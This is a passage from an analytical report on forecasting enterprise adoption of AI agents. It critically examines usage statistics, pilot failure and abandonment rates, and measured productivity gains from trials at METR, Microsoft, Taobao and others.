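Such figures depend heavily on how they are averaged. At outside organisations, Codex produced 26.8 percent of the average engineer's output tokens, but 88.3 percent of all engineers' output tokens combined. Suppose nine engineers each generate 100 tokens with ChatGPT and a tenth generates 9,000 with Codex. The average engineer's Codex share is 10 percent, but Codex's share of the total is 91 percent. The per-engineer average is better for judging how widely agents have spread. Neither figure measures finished work, because an agent can generate thousands of tokens on a task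 and fail.

People are giving Codex longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of a sample of personal-account users asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May the share was 25.6 percent. An AI classifier estimated these times from the requests, and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data. The figures measure what users asked for, not whether Codex completed the tasks or whether anyone checked the results.

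None of this gives the share of companies that use agents. The 17.3 percent is a share of people who already use OpenAI's products at work. If a company has 1,000 employees and 400 of them use ChatGPT or Codex, 17.3 percent of those users is 69 people, or 7 percent of the staff. The share of companies is even harder to estimate because it depends on how Codex users are distributed among them. If they were spread at random, a company with ten active OpenAI users would have an 85 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.827^10). If they all worked at the same few companies, the share of companies could be 17 percent or less.

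OpenAI's logs also don't represent the whole economy, because they leave out companies that buy no AI and companies that use only a rival's agents. If 300 companies switched from another coding agent to Codex, OpenAI would record 300 new adopters even though the number of companies using agents hadn't changed. OpenAI also released desktop apps and opened Codex to its free plan during the months that Johnston and colleagues studied, so some of the growth reflects easier access. Counting Codex users also misses some agent use in ChatGPT and includes some ordinary chat, since 21.9 percent of exchanges with ChatGPT used an outside tool, compared with 60.3 percent of those with Codex.

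Payment records cover more than one vendor. Benaich reports that 55.9 percent of businesses in data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), apparently drawing on the same data, describes this as more than half of all businesses. But Ramp's data cover only its own customers, whose adoption rate is more than twice the Census figure. Payment records also leave out free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

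### Which sources to trust first

For a forecast about companies in general, a sensible order of trust is:

1. Official surveys of random samples. They come first for the level of use, because they guard against mistaking enthusiasts for the whole economy. The US figures cover all AI, so they give only an upper limit for agents.
2. Usage logs and payment records. They are the best evidence on growth and on how heavily people use agents, and they guard against chatbots that respondents call agents. They apply only to the provider's customers.
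3. Private surveys that repeat the same question, such as McKinsey's. A forecaster can learn more from their changes over time than from their levels, as long as the definitions and the mix of respondents stay the same.
4. One-off surveys by companies that sell AI. Their detailed breakdowns can be useful, as Sinequa's is, but a headline figure needs support from elsewhere.
5. Stated plans, whoever collects them. They should enter a forecast only after a discount based on how similar plans turned out.

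The order changes when a question names its source. For the question about McKinsey's 2027 report, McKinsey's own earlier results are the best starting point, even if its respondents are unusually keen on AI.

Combining sources can correct a figure that is misleading on its own. In McKinsey's survey, 22 percent of smaller organisations were scaling agents, and nearly nine in ten of all respondents said their organisations used AI regularly. So about a quarter of the smaller organisations that use AI were scaling agents. If the same were true of the 25 percent of US businesses that use AI, about 6 percent of all US businesses would be scaling agents. Even that may be too high, since the AI users in McKinsey's sample are probably more advanced than most.

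## Reading pilot failure and abandonment rates

Surveys show more large companies scaling agents, yet news reports often claim that most AI projects fail. The best-known failure rate is 95 percent, and others range from 18 to 80 percent. The rates differ so much mainly because they measure different things, and two of the most quoted figures do not measure failure.

### The 95 percent figure

The 95 percent figure comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a study of how companies use generative AI. MIT NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops ways for AI agents to work together, surveyed 153 leaders, conducted 52 interviews and reviewed over 300 public AI projects.

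The summary's claim that 95 percent of organisations are getting zero return is based on figures for tools built for a particular task, such as analysing contracts. Of the organisations studied, 60 percent evaluated such a tool, 20 percent ran a pilot and 5 percent reached production. The other 95 percent therefore includes the 40 percent of organisations that never evaluated a tool and the 40 percent that evaluated one but didn't run a pilot. Among organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter reached production (5 ÷ 20), so the failure rate was 75 percent.

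Even the 75 percent figure depends on a strict definition of success. MIT NANDA counted a tool as successfully implemented if users or executives had remarked that it caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each clerk ten minutes a day might not qualify. The lack of such a remark also doesn't show that the return was zero, since many companies never measure their returns.

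Other results in the same study are hard to reconcile with a 95 percent failure rate. Tools that companies developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, and tools they built themselves about 33 percent. Any combination of the two groups would average at least about 33 percent, not 5 percent. About 83 percent of general chatbot pilots led to regular use.

The sample is also small. If the 5 percent came from the 52 organisations in the interviews, it represents two or three of them, and three out of 52 has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 16 percent. MIT NANDA calls its figures only "directionally accurate" and warns that it may not have observed projects for long enough. Large companies took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full implementation, so few of the pilots they began in 2025 could have got that far before the study came out that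 July.

MIT NANDA concludes that most tools fail because they cannot remember or learn, and it recommends agent frameworks, including its own, as part of the remedy. Its interest in promoting its own framework is a reason to be careful with the explanation, though it does not make the data wrong.

Despite these criticisms, the evidence supports a more modest finding that by mid-2025, task-specific tools had rarely produced a large effect that managers could see, while general chatbots had spread easily. Similarly, only about 6 percent of respondents to McKinsey's later survey reported that AI had a large effect on profit. But people may keep using AI after a tool fails. One lawyer told MIT NANDA that her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, and that she still drafted in ChatGPT.

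### What the other figures measure

The research firm S&P Global asked a clearer question in its survey for *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025). Respondents estimated the percentage of AI projects at the proof-of-concept stage (an early trial much like a pilot) that their organisation abandoned before production. The average was 46 percent. The share of companies that abandoned most of their projects rose from 17 to 42 percent in a year. News reports usually quote the 42 percent, which is a share of companies, not projects.

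In S&P Global's next survey, companies reported terminating an average of 26 percent of the AI projects they had started in the previous 12 months (S&P Global, 2026). This does not show that abandonment fell from 46 to 26 percent, because the question changed and the newer projects had less time to fail.

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027. Its press release also reports a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll asked how much their organisations had invested in agents, not how many projects they had cancelled. It is also unclear which projects the 40 percent covers. A pilot started in November 2027 would have little time to fail before the deadline. If companies were already dropping 46 percent of AI projects before production in 2024, cancelling 40 percent of agent projects over two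 and a half years would not be unusual.

Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, which apparently looks back at the same deadline, gives a figure of at least 50 percent. The earlier forecast was technically right because it set only a minimum, but that minimum was too low to give much idea of the eventual number.

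Another common figure comes from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), in which 25 percent of respondents said their organisation had moved at least 40 percent of its AI experiments into production. The News International's headline, *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026), presents this share of companies as a share of pilots. If every company ran the same number of pilots, the share reaching production could be anywhere from 10 percent (if a quarter of companies moved 40 percent of their pilots into production and the rest moved none) to almost 55 percent (if a quarter moved all of them and the rest moved just under 40 percent).

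In Deloitte's survey, 54 percent of respondents expected their organisation to reach the 40 percent level within three to six months. If companies followed through on this as they did on their plans to cut jobs in McKinsey's survey, the share at that level would have risen from 25 to about 38 percent (25 + 0.44 × 29).

| Figure | Sample | What it counts | Time allowed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
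| MIT NANDA, 95% | 153 survey responses, 52 interviews, over 300 public projects | Organisations without a task-specific tool that had a marked, lasting effect | Possibly too short, by its own account | Measurement, mainly from interviews |
| S&P Global, 42% | 1,006 IT and business professionals in North America and Europe, late 2024 | Companies that abandon most AI projects before production | No set period | Measurement, from respondents' estimates |
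| Gartner, over 40% | None for cancellations | Agent projects that companies cancel | Until the end of 2027 | Prediction |
| Deloitte, 25% | 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries, August to September 2025 | Companies with at least 40% of AI experiments in production | Up to the survey date | Measurement, from respondents' estimates |

The newest abandonment figure, from November 2026, is in the headline of Hale (2026), *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, which says that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. The figure appears without a sample size, a period or a definition of abandonment, and it deserves little weight until those are known. Five months earlier, *AI Rollback* (2026), a story by the news agency ANI, reported a survey by the company CambrianEdge.ai in which only 18 percent of organisations had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives.

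Both figures are shares of firms, which depend heavily on how many projects each firm has tried. If each project has a 10 percent chance of being dropped, 19 percent of firms with two projects will have dropped at least one (1 − 0.9²), compared with 65 percent of firms with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The share of firms that have ever abandoned a project can therefore rise just because firms are trying more projects.

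### One group of pilots, three failure rates

Suppose a group of companies starts 100 pilots in the same month, and a researcher follows them for 24 months. The numbers are invented.

| Months since start | In production | Abandoned | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 75 |
| 12 | 28 | 25 | 47 |
| 24 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

If the researcher counts every pilot outside production as a failure, the same group of pilots has a failure rate of 85 percent at month 6 and 60 percent at month 24. If she counts only the abandoned pilots in that group, the rate is 40 percent at month 24.

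Some published failure figures include unfinished pilots. Mitchell (2026), in *Most AI projects stall at pilot stage, survey finds*, reports that 78 percent of organisations surveyed by the company Orgvue had seen AI projects "fail or stall". That total adds the 35 percent that reported failures to the 43 percent whose projects were still in the pilot stage.

An unfinished pilot may still succeed, so the researcher should treat it as undecided and give a range. At month 24, the final failure rate could be from 40 percent, if all 20 unfinished pilots reach production, to 60 percent, if none do. At month 6, the range is 10 to 85 percent, which is too wide to be useful. Leaving out the unfinished pilots doesn't solve the problem, because pilots that finish early may differ from those that take longer. In this example, companies had abandoned 40 percent of the finished pilots by month 6 and 50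 percent by month 24.

Older pilots can help predict how newer ones will end. Of the 75 older pilots that were unfinished at month 6, one third (25) reached production by month 24. If a newer group of 100 pilots has 18 in production and 72 unfinished at month 6, a reasonable forecast for month 24 is 42 in production (18 + 72 ÷ 3). This assumes that the newer pilots will progress like the older ones, and a much better AI model could make the forecast too low.

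Rapid growth in the number of pilots also makes failure look more common, because a larger share of them are recent. Suppose companies started 100 pilots two years ago, 200 a year ago and 400 six months ago, and each group progresses as in the table. Only 156 of the 700 pilots, or 22 percent, are now in production, although every group is on course to reach 40 percent after two years.

In S&P Global's 2026 results for energy companies and utilities, 37 percent of the AI projects started in the previous 12 months were running and delivering value, and 34 percent had ended. The remaining 29 percent were in neither category, so the eventual failure rate could be anywhere from 34 to 63 percent, or higher if companies later withdraw some of the projects that are now running.

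### How adoption can grow while most pilots fail

Companies can afford many failed pilots because pilots cost little compared with production. According to Deloitte, a pilot can typically run for a few months with a small team and cleaned-up data, whereas production requires links to existing systems, security reviews and continuing maintenance. Suppose Calder runs ten pilots at €10,000 each and abandons eight. If the two remaining agents each save €60,000 a year after all costs except the pilots, Calder recovers the €100,000 it spent on pilots within a year.

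A company can also deploy a successful agent at other sites. If one of Calder's two successes is an invoice agent in one warehouse, and Calder extends it to 11 others, the company has 13 agents in regular use even though eight of its pilots failed.

Failed projects often get another try. Channel Dive, a trade publication, quotes one practitioner's advice that companies may need several attempts, and that it can be better to throw a pilot away and start again with what the team has learned. Suppose companies try agents on 100 tasks, 60 percent of pilots fail, and companies retry each failed task up to twice. After three rounds, about 118 of 196 pilots have failed, which is still 60 percent, but 78 of the 100 tasks have a working agent. This calculation gives every attempt the same chance of success. A better model may raise that chance, but retries will keep failing if the company still refuses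 the agent access to the data it needs.

S&P Global's late-2024 survey is the best evidence that abandonment and adoption can rise together. The share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects rose from 17 to 42 percent in a year, while the share using generative AI across the whole organisation rose from 13 to 27 percent. Overall use also exceeded companies' plans. A year earlier, 47 percent had expected to have generative AI deployed by late 2024, but 60 percent did.

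Similarly, the energy companies in the 2026 survey ended more of their AI projects than the average company (34 percent compared with 26 percent), but more of them had integrated agents across the organisation (27 percent compared with 18 percent). Gartner also expects fast adoption alongside high cancellation. In the same press release, it predicts that over 40 percent of agent projects will be cancelled and that agents will make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions by themselves by 2028, up from none in 2024.

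But high abandonment is not a good sign in itself. In S&P Global's late-2024 survey, the share of organisations reporting that generative AI had helped them manage costs fell from 79 to 74 percent, and the share reporting help with revenue growth fell from 81 to 76 percent. S&P Global (2025) also notes that project failure rates had been falling before the jump, and suggests that companies were rushing. The abandoned projects probably included both sensible experiments and wasted spending.

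### Signs of a real stall

A forecaster who wants to know whether adoption is stalling should look at how many pilots companies start and how many agents they withdraw from production. Suppose a company starts 20 pilots in a year, takes eight into production and withdraws two older agents, for a net gain of six. If it later starts only ten, takes four into production and withdraws four older agents, it gains none. The pilot failure rate is 60 percent in both years, so a forecaster who looked only at that rate would miss the change.

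Spending plans do not suggest that companies will soon start fewer pilots. Between January and April, Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. It found that 85 percent of business function leaders planned to increase AI spending that year. Only 22 percent of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or put it first in their planning. A count of new pilots would be stronger evidence than spending plans, but none of these surveys provides one.

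In S&P Global's energy sample, 34 percent of all projects had ended, including 9 percent that companies had withdrawn after deployment. Another 37 percent were still running, so 46 percent had reached deployment, and companies had withdrawn up to a fifth of these new deployments within about a year. One year's figure cannot show a trend, but a rise in the next survey would be a warning.

A growing backlog of old, unfinished pilots would be another warning. In *Agentic AI Use Cases*, a podcast on S&P Global's 2026 survey, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) describe a "clogged project pipeline" in which many AI projects remain in limited deployment, even though companies see most projects as delivering value. But *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by the research and advisory firm ISG, found that 31 percent of the AI uses it studied were in full production in 2025, twice the share in ISG's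 2024 study. A forecaster would need to know how long the unfinished pilots have been running to tell a backlog from a wave of new ones.

### Comparison with earlier software projects

Many company software projects were failing long before generative AI. *AI failure pattern library*, a collection of statistics on AI projects, attributes to the research organisation RAND an estimate that 80 percent of AI projects fail, twice the rate for IT projects without AI. That implies that about 40 percent of IT projects without AI fail.

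Part of the difference could come from when the counting starts. A company that installs a new payroll system has usually tried or seen several products first, and nobody records the rejected ones as failed projects. With AI, the company often makes that choice during the pilot, and many failure statistics include pilots. If companies abandon 46 percent of AI projects before production, as in S&P Global's survey, and the rest fail at the same 40 percent rate as ordinary IT projects, the total failure rate is 68 percent (1 − 0.54 × 0.60). Counting from the pilot would then explain 28 of the 40 points between the two rates.

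The comparison is rough, since a "failed" IT project may be one the company cancelled or one it finished late and over budget. Still, companies kept adopting payroll systems, databases and online shops despite many failures, so a failure rate of around 40 percent for agent projects would be weak evidence that adoption is about to stop.

### Which causes a better model would remove

Better models should speed up adoption if most projects fail because the agent makes mistakes, but they will help much less if most fail because the agent cannot reach the company's data. The table sorts the main causes that companies report. The last column is a judgement, not a survey result.

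| Reported cause | Evidence | Would a better model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate output | 29% of organisations in S&P Global's late-2024 survey had doubts about accuracy | Largely |
| Tools that do not remember or learn | MIT NANDA's main explanation | Largely, if the new system keeps a record of earlier work |
| Cost | 37% in the late-2024 survey named it as a challenge | Partly. Fewer mistakes mean less checking, but heavier use can raise the bill |
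| Links to existing systems | Among the most common technical problems for energy companies in 2026 | Partly. An agent can write some of the connecting code, but the company must still approve and maintain it |
| Staff resistance | 28% in the late-2024 survey | Partly. It may win over people who dislike poor output, but not those who fear for their jobs |
| Data access | 15% of organisations with this problem in the 2026 survey said that it had halted an initiative or led to its failure | Hardly |
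| Unclear aims | Gartner puts poor choice of use and lack of business value first | No |

Reported causes are not fully reliable, because the people who ran a project may prefer to blame the data or the budget rather than their own choices. The answers can also be hard to interpret. *New report claims that while insufficient budget is the biggest barrier* (Hale, 2026) reports that a shortage of money is the main obstacle to scaling AI, yet most bosses say that more money alone is not the answer and that data and misaligned priorities are bigger problems. MIT NANDA plays down model quality as a cause, although its survey respondents rated model quality the second most common barrier, after resistance to new tools.

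A pilot can also fail for several reasons at once, and a better model helps only if it removes enough of them. Suppose companies abandon 40 pilots, and inaccurate output is a cause in 20. If 12 of those 20 also lacked access to the right data, a perfectly accurate model would rescue at most eight pilots, or a fifth of the total. A survey that lets respondents tick several causes would list inaccurate output in half of the failures, which overstates how many pilots a better model could rescue.

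Restarted projects would provide a more direct test. If a company repeats an abandoned pilot with a newer model but the same data, systems and aims, and it reaches production, the old model was probably the obstacle. If the pilot fails again for the same reasons, a forecaster should not expect the next model to help much either, at least for that kind of work.

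## Judging measured productivity gains

An agent that a company keeps after a pilot still has to save the company more than it costs. Estimates of AI's effect on work speed range from a threefold speed-up to a slowdown, partly because researchers measure the effect in very different ways.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Randomised trials are the best evidence that AI caused a change. Researchers randomly choose who may use the tool, or on which tasks, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) distinguishes laboratory trials, which isolate one mechanism under controlled conditions, from field trials, which show how people behave in their actual jobs. Field trials are more useful for forecasting adoption, but they take so long that the tools are often out of date by the time the results appear.

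Studies of company rollouts come second. They can follow thousands of people using current tools on real work for months, so they show whether a gain lasts and how use spreads. But people choose whether to use the tool, so researchers have to estimate what the users would have done without it.

Self-reports are the weakest evidence on the size of a gain. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If a researcher spends one hour on a dashboard that would have taken ten without AI, she has worked ten times as fast, even if the dashboard hardly helps her project.

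The value figures may also be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know how wrong earlier estimates were, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

Self-reports are still useful for forecasting adoption, because people tend to keep using tools that they believe help them.

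### METR's two trials

In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 developers who completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers defined each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95% interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

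This result is now mainly of historical interest. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, which more than half of them had never used. Becker and colleagues said at the time that later models might well speed up the same kind of work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4 percent reduction, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include zero, so the data do not establish a speed-up in either group.

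METR thinks the true reduction was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip ruled out AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four, or 38 of the 100 hours. If she withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps most, the trial includes 70 hours of work, of which AI saves 14. The trial would estimate a saving of 20 percent instead of 38 percent.

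Unfinished tasks can also make working without AI look faster than it is. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If people give up on the tasks that take longest without AI, the measured times come from the quicker tasks that remain.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 percent across the whole sample and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. Developers were most likely to withhold tasks like these, so the 6 percent estimate is probably too low, though the size of the bias is unknown. The withheld tasks may have been more extreme than any in the trial, so 12 percent is not an upper limit.

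The refusals are also evidence of adoption. METR offered developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves, and some turned it down rather than do half of that work without AI. This is stronger evidence of attachment to a tool than a favourable survey answer, because refusing meant giving up money. Lower pay may explain some of the refusals, since METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial. The refusals do not prove that AI made these developers faster, as developers in the first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed. They also do not show that developers would let an agent work unsupervised.

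### Microsoft's rollout

The best evidence on current coding agents in a large company comes from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of the company's engineers between January and April 2026. The engineers had two new command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They already had older AI tools in their code editors, so the study measures what the agents added beyond those tools.

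The researchers estimated what early users would have done without the agents by comparing them with engineers who never used either one. They used 15 months of earlier data to model how the two groups' merged pull requests rose and fell together, then projected the users' numbers forward. The users merged 24 percent more than projected (14.5 to 33.7 percent). The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025, they found no effect, as expected.

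The 24 percent applies to engineers who used an agent in the first week of the rollout and were already merging code regularly. Later and less keen users may gain less. Something else may also have changed for the early users in January, such as a product deadline. The study compared having a command-line agent with not having one, so it does not contradict the Fable 5 study, which compared stronger and weaker models. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

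Murphy-Hill and colleagues also studied how Copilot CLI spread. The strongest predictor of whether an engineer tried it was use by "skip-level peers", the people who share the engineer's manager's manager. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216 percent higher when more than a quarter of these peers had used it in the past two weeks than when none had. The odds were 82 percent higher if the engineer's manager used it.

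Odds differ from probabilities. Suppose an engineer whose peers do not use the tool has a 2 percent chance of trying it in any given week. If the odds are 216 percent higher for an engineer whose peers do use it, that engineer's weekly chance is about 6 percent. Over ten weeks, the chance of trying it at least once would be about 46 percent for the engineer whose peers use it and 18 percent for the other.

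Some coworkers who adopt the same tool may do so independently, since similar people often work together. If coworkers do influence each other, use should speed up inside a company once a few teams have started, and it should differ widely between departments that have the same tools.

Counts of first use overstate lasting adoption, perhaps most of all among people who already use AI heavily. Engineers who had used Copilot in their code editor on at least 60 days had 83 percent higher odds of trying the command-line version than those who had never used it in their editor, but lower odds of still using the command-line version regularly over the first two weeks. They may have gone back to the editor version they knew.

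### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the pull requests they merged per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

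The announcement itself changed little. Using difference-in-differences, He and colleagues estimated that a developer's output rose by about 12 percent at first use and kept growing with experience, reaching about 1.5 times the earlier level at the amount of use seen in April 2026. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and reached everyone at about the same time, so the data cannot show how much of it was due to AI.

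The size of the individual gain is also uncertain. Estimates of the average increase in output after adoption range from 14 to 42 percent, depending on the statistical method. The quarter of users who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while those who used it least gained nothing. But people who write more code also have more reason to use AI, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

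He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had gamed the target. If developers had split their work into smaller pieces, the median pull request would have shrunk, but it grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers therefore probably produced more code, though these checks don't measure how useful it was.

Output rose by 44 percent in projects created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller gain could not be distinguished from zero. *Vibe Coding* proposes that AI's gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code. This would explain why some field experiments found 26 percent more completed tasks while METR's first trial found a slowdown. The company's results fit this idea, although its newer projects also used more modern technology. A bank or insurer with decades-old systems should therefore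 expect smaller gains than a software company with many new projects.

Much of the burden fell on reviewers. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, but this would not reveal slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

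### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Speeding up one part of a job can save no more time than that part used to take. If AI makes a share *s* of a job *k* times as fast, the share of total time saved is:

*s* × (1 − 1/*k*)

Dubach (2026) says in a blog post that writing code makes up 25 to 35 percent of software development. Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them, or 30 percent, writing code. If an agent makes this three times as fast, it takes 4 hours and she saves 8, or 20 percent of her week. The other 28 hours of design, meetings, testing and review take as long as before.

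| Change | Hours saved | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Coding three times as fast | 8 | 20% |
| Coding six times as fast | 10 | 25% |
| Coding instant | 12 | 30% |
| Coding and another 12 hours of work three times as fast | 16 | 40% |
| Coding three times as fast, but three more hours of review | 5 | 12.5% |

Doubling the agent's coding speed adds only 5 points to the saving, whereas applying the original speed-up to twice as much of the job doubles the saving. So whether a new model can take on other parts of the job matters more to a forecaster than whether it does better at a part that agents already handle well.

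A bottleneck can also arise when work passes from one person to another. Suppose a team can write 20 changes a week and review 24. If agents double its writing to 40 changes, the team can still review only 24, so its finished output rises by 20 percent and the queue grows by 16 changes a week. The team can hire reviewers, write fewer changes, automate some reviews or check less carefully. The company that He and colleagues studied relied mainly on automation, but its human review also became less thorough.

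### Evidence outside software

The strongest recent field trials outside software come from customer service. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an AI assistant that suggested replies to human staff at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. In early 2024, Alibaba randomly gave access to about half of 5,940 fairly new workers. Chats became only 1.1 percent shorter on average, partly because staff used the suggestions in just over a fifth of them. Customer ratings rose slightly, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem. Workers who had the best ratings before the trial got worse, apparently because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

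A second Taobao trial, in August 2024, tested an agent that handled chats itself while a worker supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent was eligible for only 5.8 percent of chats. Those chats became 16.8 percent shorter, but the average length across all chats fell by only 3.2 percent. Part of that reduction came from chats the agent never handled, because supervising workers had more attention left for them.

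The agent finished about a third of its chats alone. The table compares the agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish. Customers rated chats on a five-point scale.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Software called in a worker for a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change |
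| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
| Software called in a worker because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |

Based on these figures, the agent shortened a chat by about 65 percent when it succeeded and lengthened it by about 20 percent on average when it failed and handed over to a worker. If all chats would otherwise take equally long, doubling the share that the agent finishes alone from 35 to 70 percent would quadruple the saving, from about 10 to about 40 percent of total chat time. This is one way a more reliable model could have a large effect on adoption, and the models of August 2024 are now far out of date. However, chat length is only a rough guide to labour cost because workers handled about three chats at a time.

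Customers who got an answer from the agent alone were no more likely to return with the same problem, but they rated it much lower. A company that measured only speed and repeat contacts would have missed the lower ratings.

For general office work, the main evidence is a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meetings. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, found that it mainly affected work habits that people could change on their own. Workers completed documents moderately faster but did not spend significantly less time in meetings, which they would have to rearrange with colleagues. A 2026 revision covers 7,137 workers at 66 firms. According to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, those offered the tool spent about 1.4 fewer hours a week on email, a 12 percent cut.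 That is 3.5 percent of a 40-hour week, and the researchers found no clear change in how many tasks people completed.

The legal trials found larger gains, but on narrower tasks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that AI assistance made reviewers faster and more accurate on debt cases in which a creditor asks to win because the defendant has not responded. The paper also describes an earlier trial with 206 law students, in which highlighting the relevant passages of a complaint cut reading time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time. Highlights may be easier to check than summaries because they keep the reader in the original text. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) summarises another trial, in which AI tools raised the quality points that people earned per minute of legal work by 34 to 140 percent,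 depending on the tool and task. Set exercises like these leave out clients, negotiations and waiting for the court.

In a study of accountants reported by Stanford University's business school, senior staff stepped in when the AI's confidence fell. Junior staff more often accepted its output even when the software flagged it as uncertain, and they gained less. In customer service at a call centre, by contrast, novices gained most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites the call centre finding and an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percent less likely to solve a task beyond the model's abilities.

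Sales results are easier to check, because a customer either buys or doesn't. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) studied seven uses of AI at an online retailer and found effects on sales ranging from nothing detectable to 16.3 percent. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that a sales agent did as well as human chat staff on 20 websites at 1.8 percent of the cost per conversation. But Tannenbaum's company makes the agent, so the result needs an independent trial before a forecaster relies on it.

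Microsoft's 24 percent is a poor guide to gains for lawyers or accountants, because their work is usually harder to check than code. Their gains are more likely to follow the same general pattern, growing with practice, varying greatly between tasks and putting pressure on whoever checks the results. A forecaster can roughly estimate a department's direct gain by multiplying the share of work an agent can take on by the percentage of time it saves on that work. In the Taobao trial this gives 5.8 percent × 16.8 percent, or about 1 percent.

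### Why gains may not reach company profit

People can work faster for a long time before their employer earns more. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents reporting any profit from AI stayed flat even as more large companies scaled agents. Saving each employee 1.4 hours of email a week does not lower the wage bill. The company gains only if employees use that time for something valuable or if the company eventually needs fewer employees.

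Even a real productivity gain can be small next to total profit. Suppose a hypothetical company has an operating profit of €10 million and 30 developers who cost €100,000 each a year. If they become 24 percent more productive, the company could get the same output for about €580,000 less. If it captures half of that by hiring less or selling more, and loses the rest to longer queues and less valuable work, it gains €290,000 a year. Tools at €500 per developer a month would cost €180,000 a year, leaving €110,000, or about 1 percent of profit. Few managers would notice this among ordinary changes in sales and prices.

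Tool costs can also grow faster than output. At the company with the doubling target, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level over the same period, so spending per pull request increased more than tenfold.

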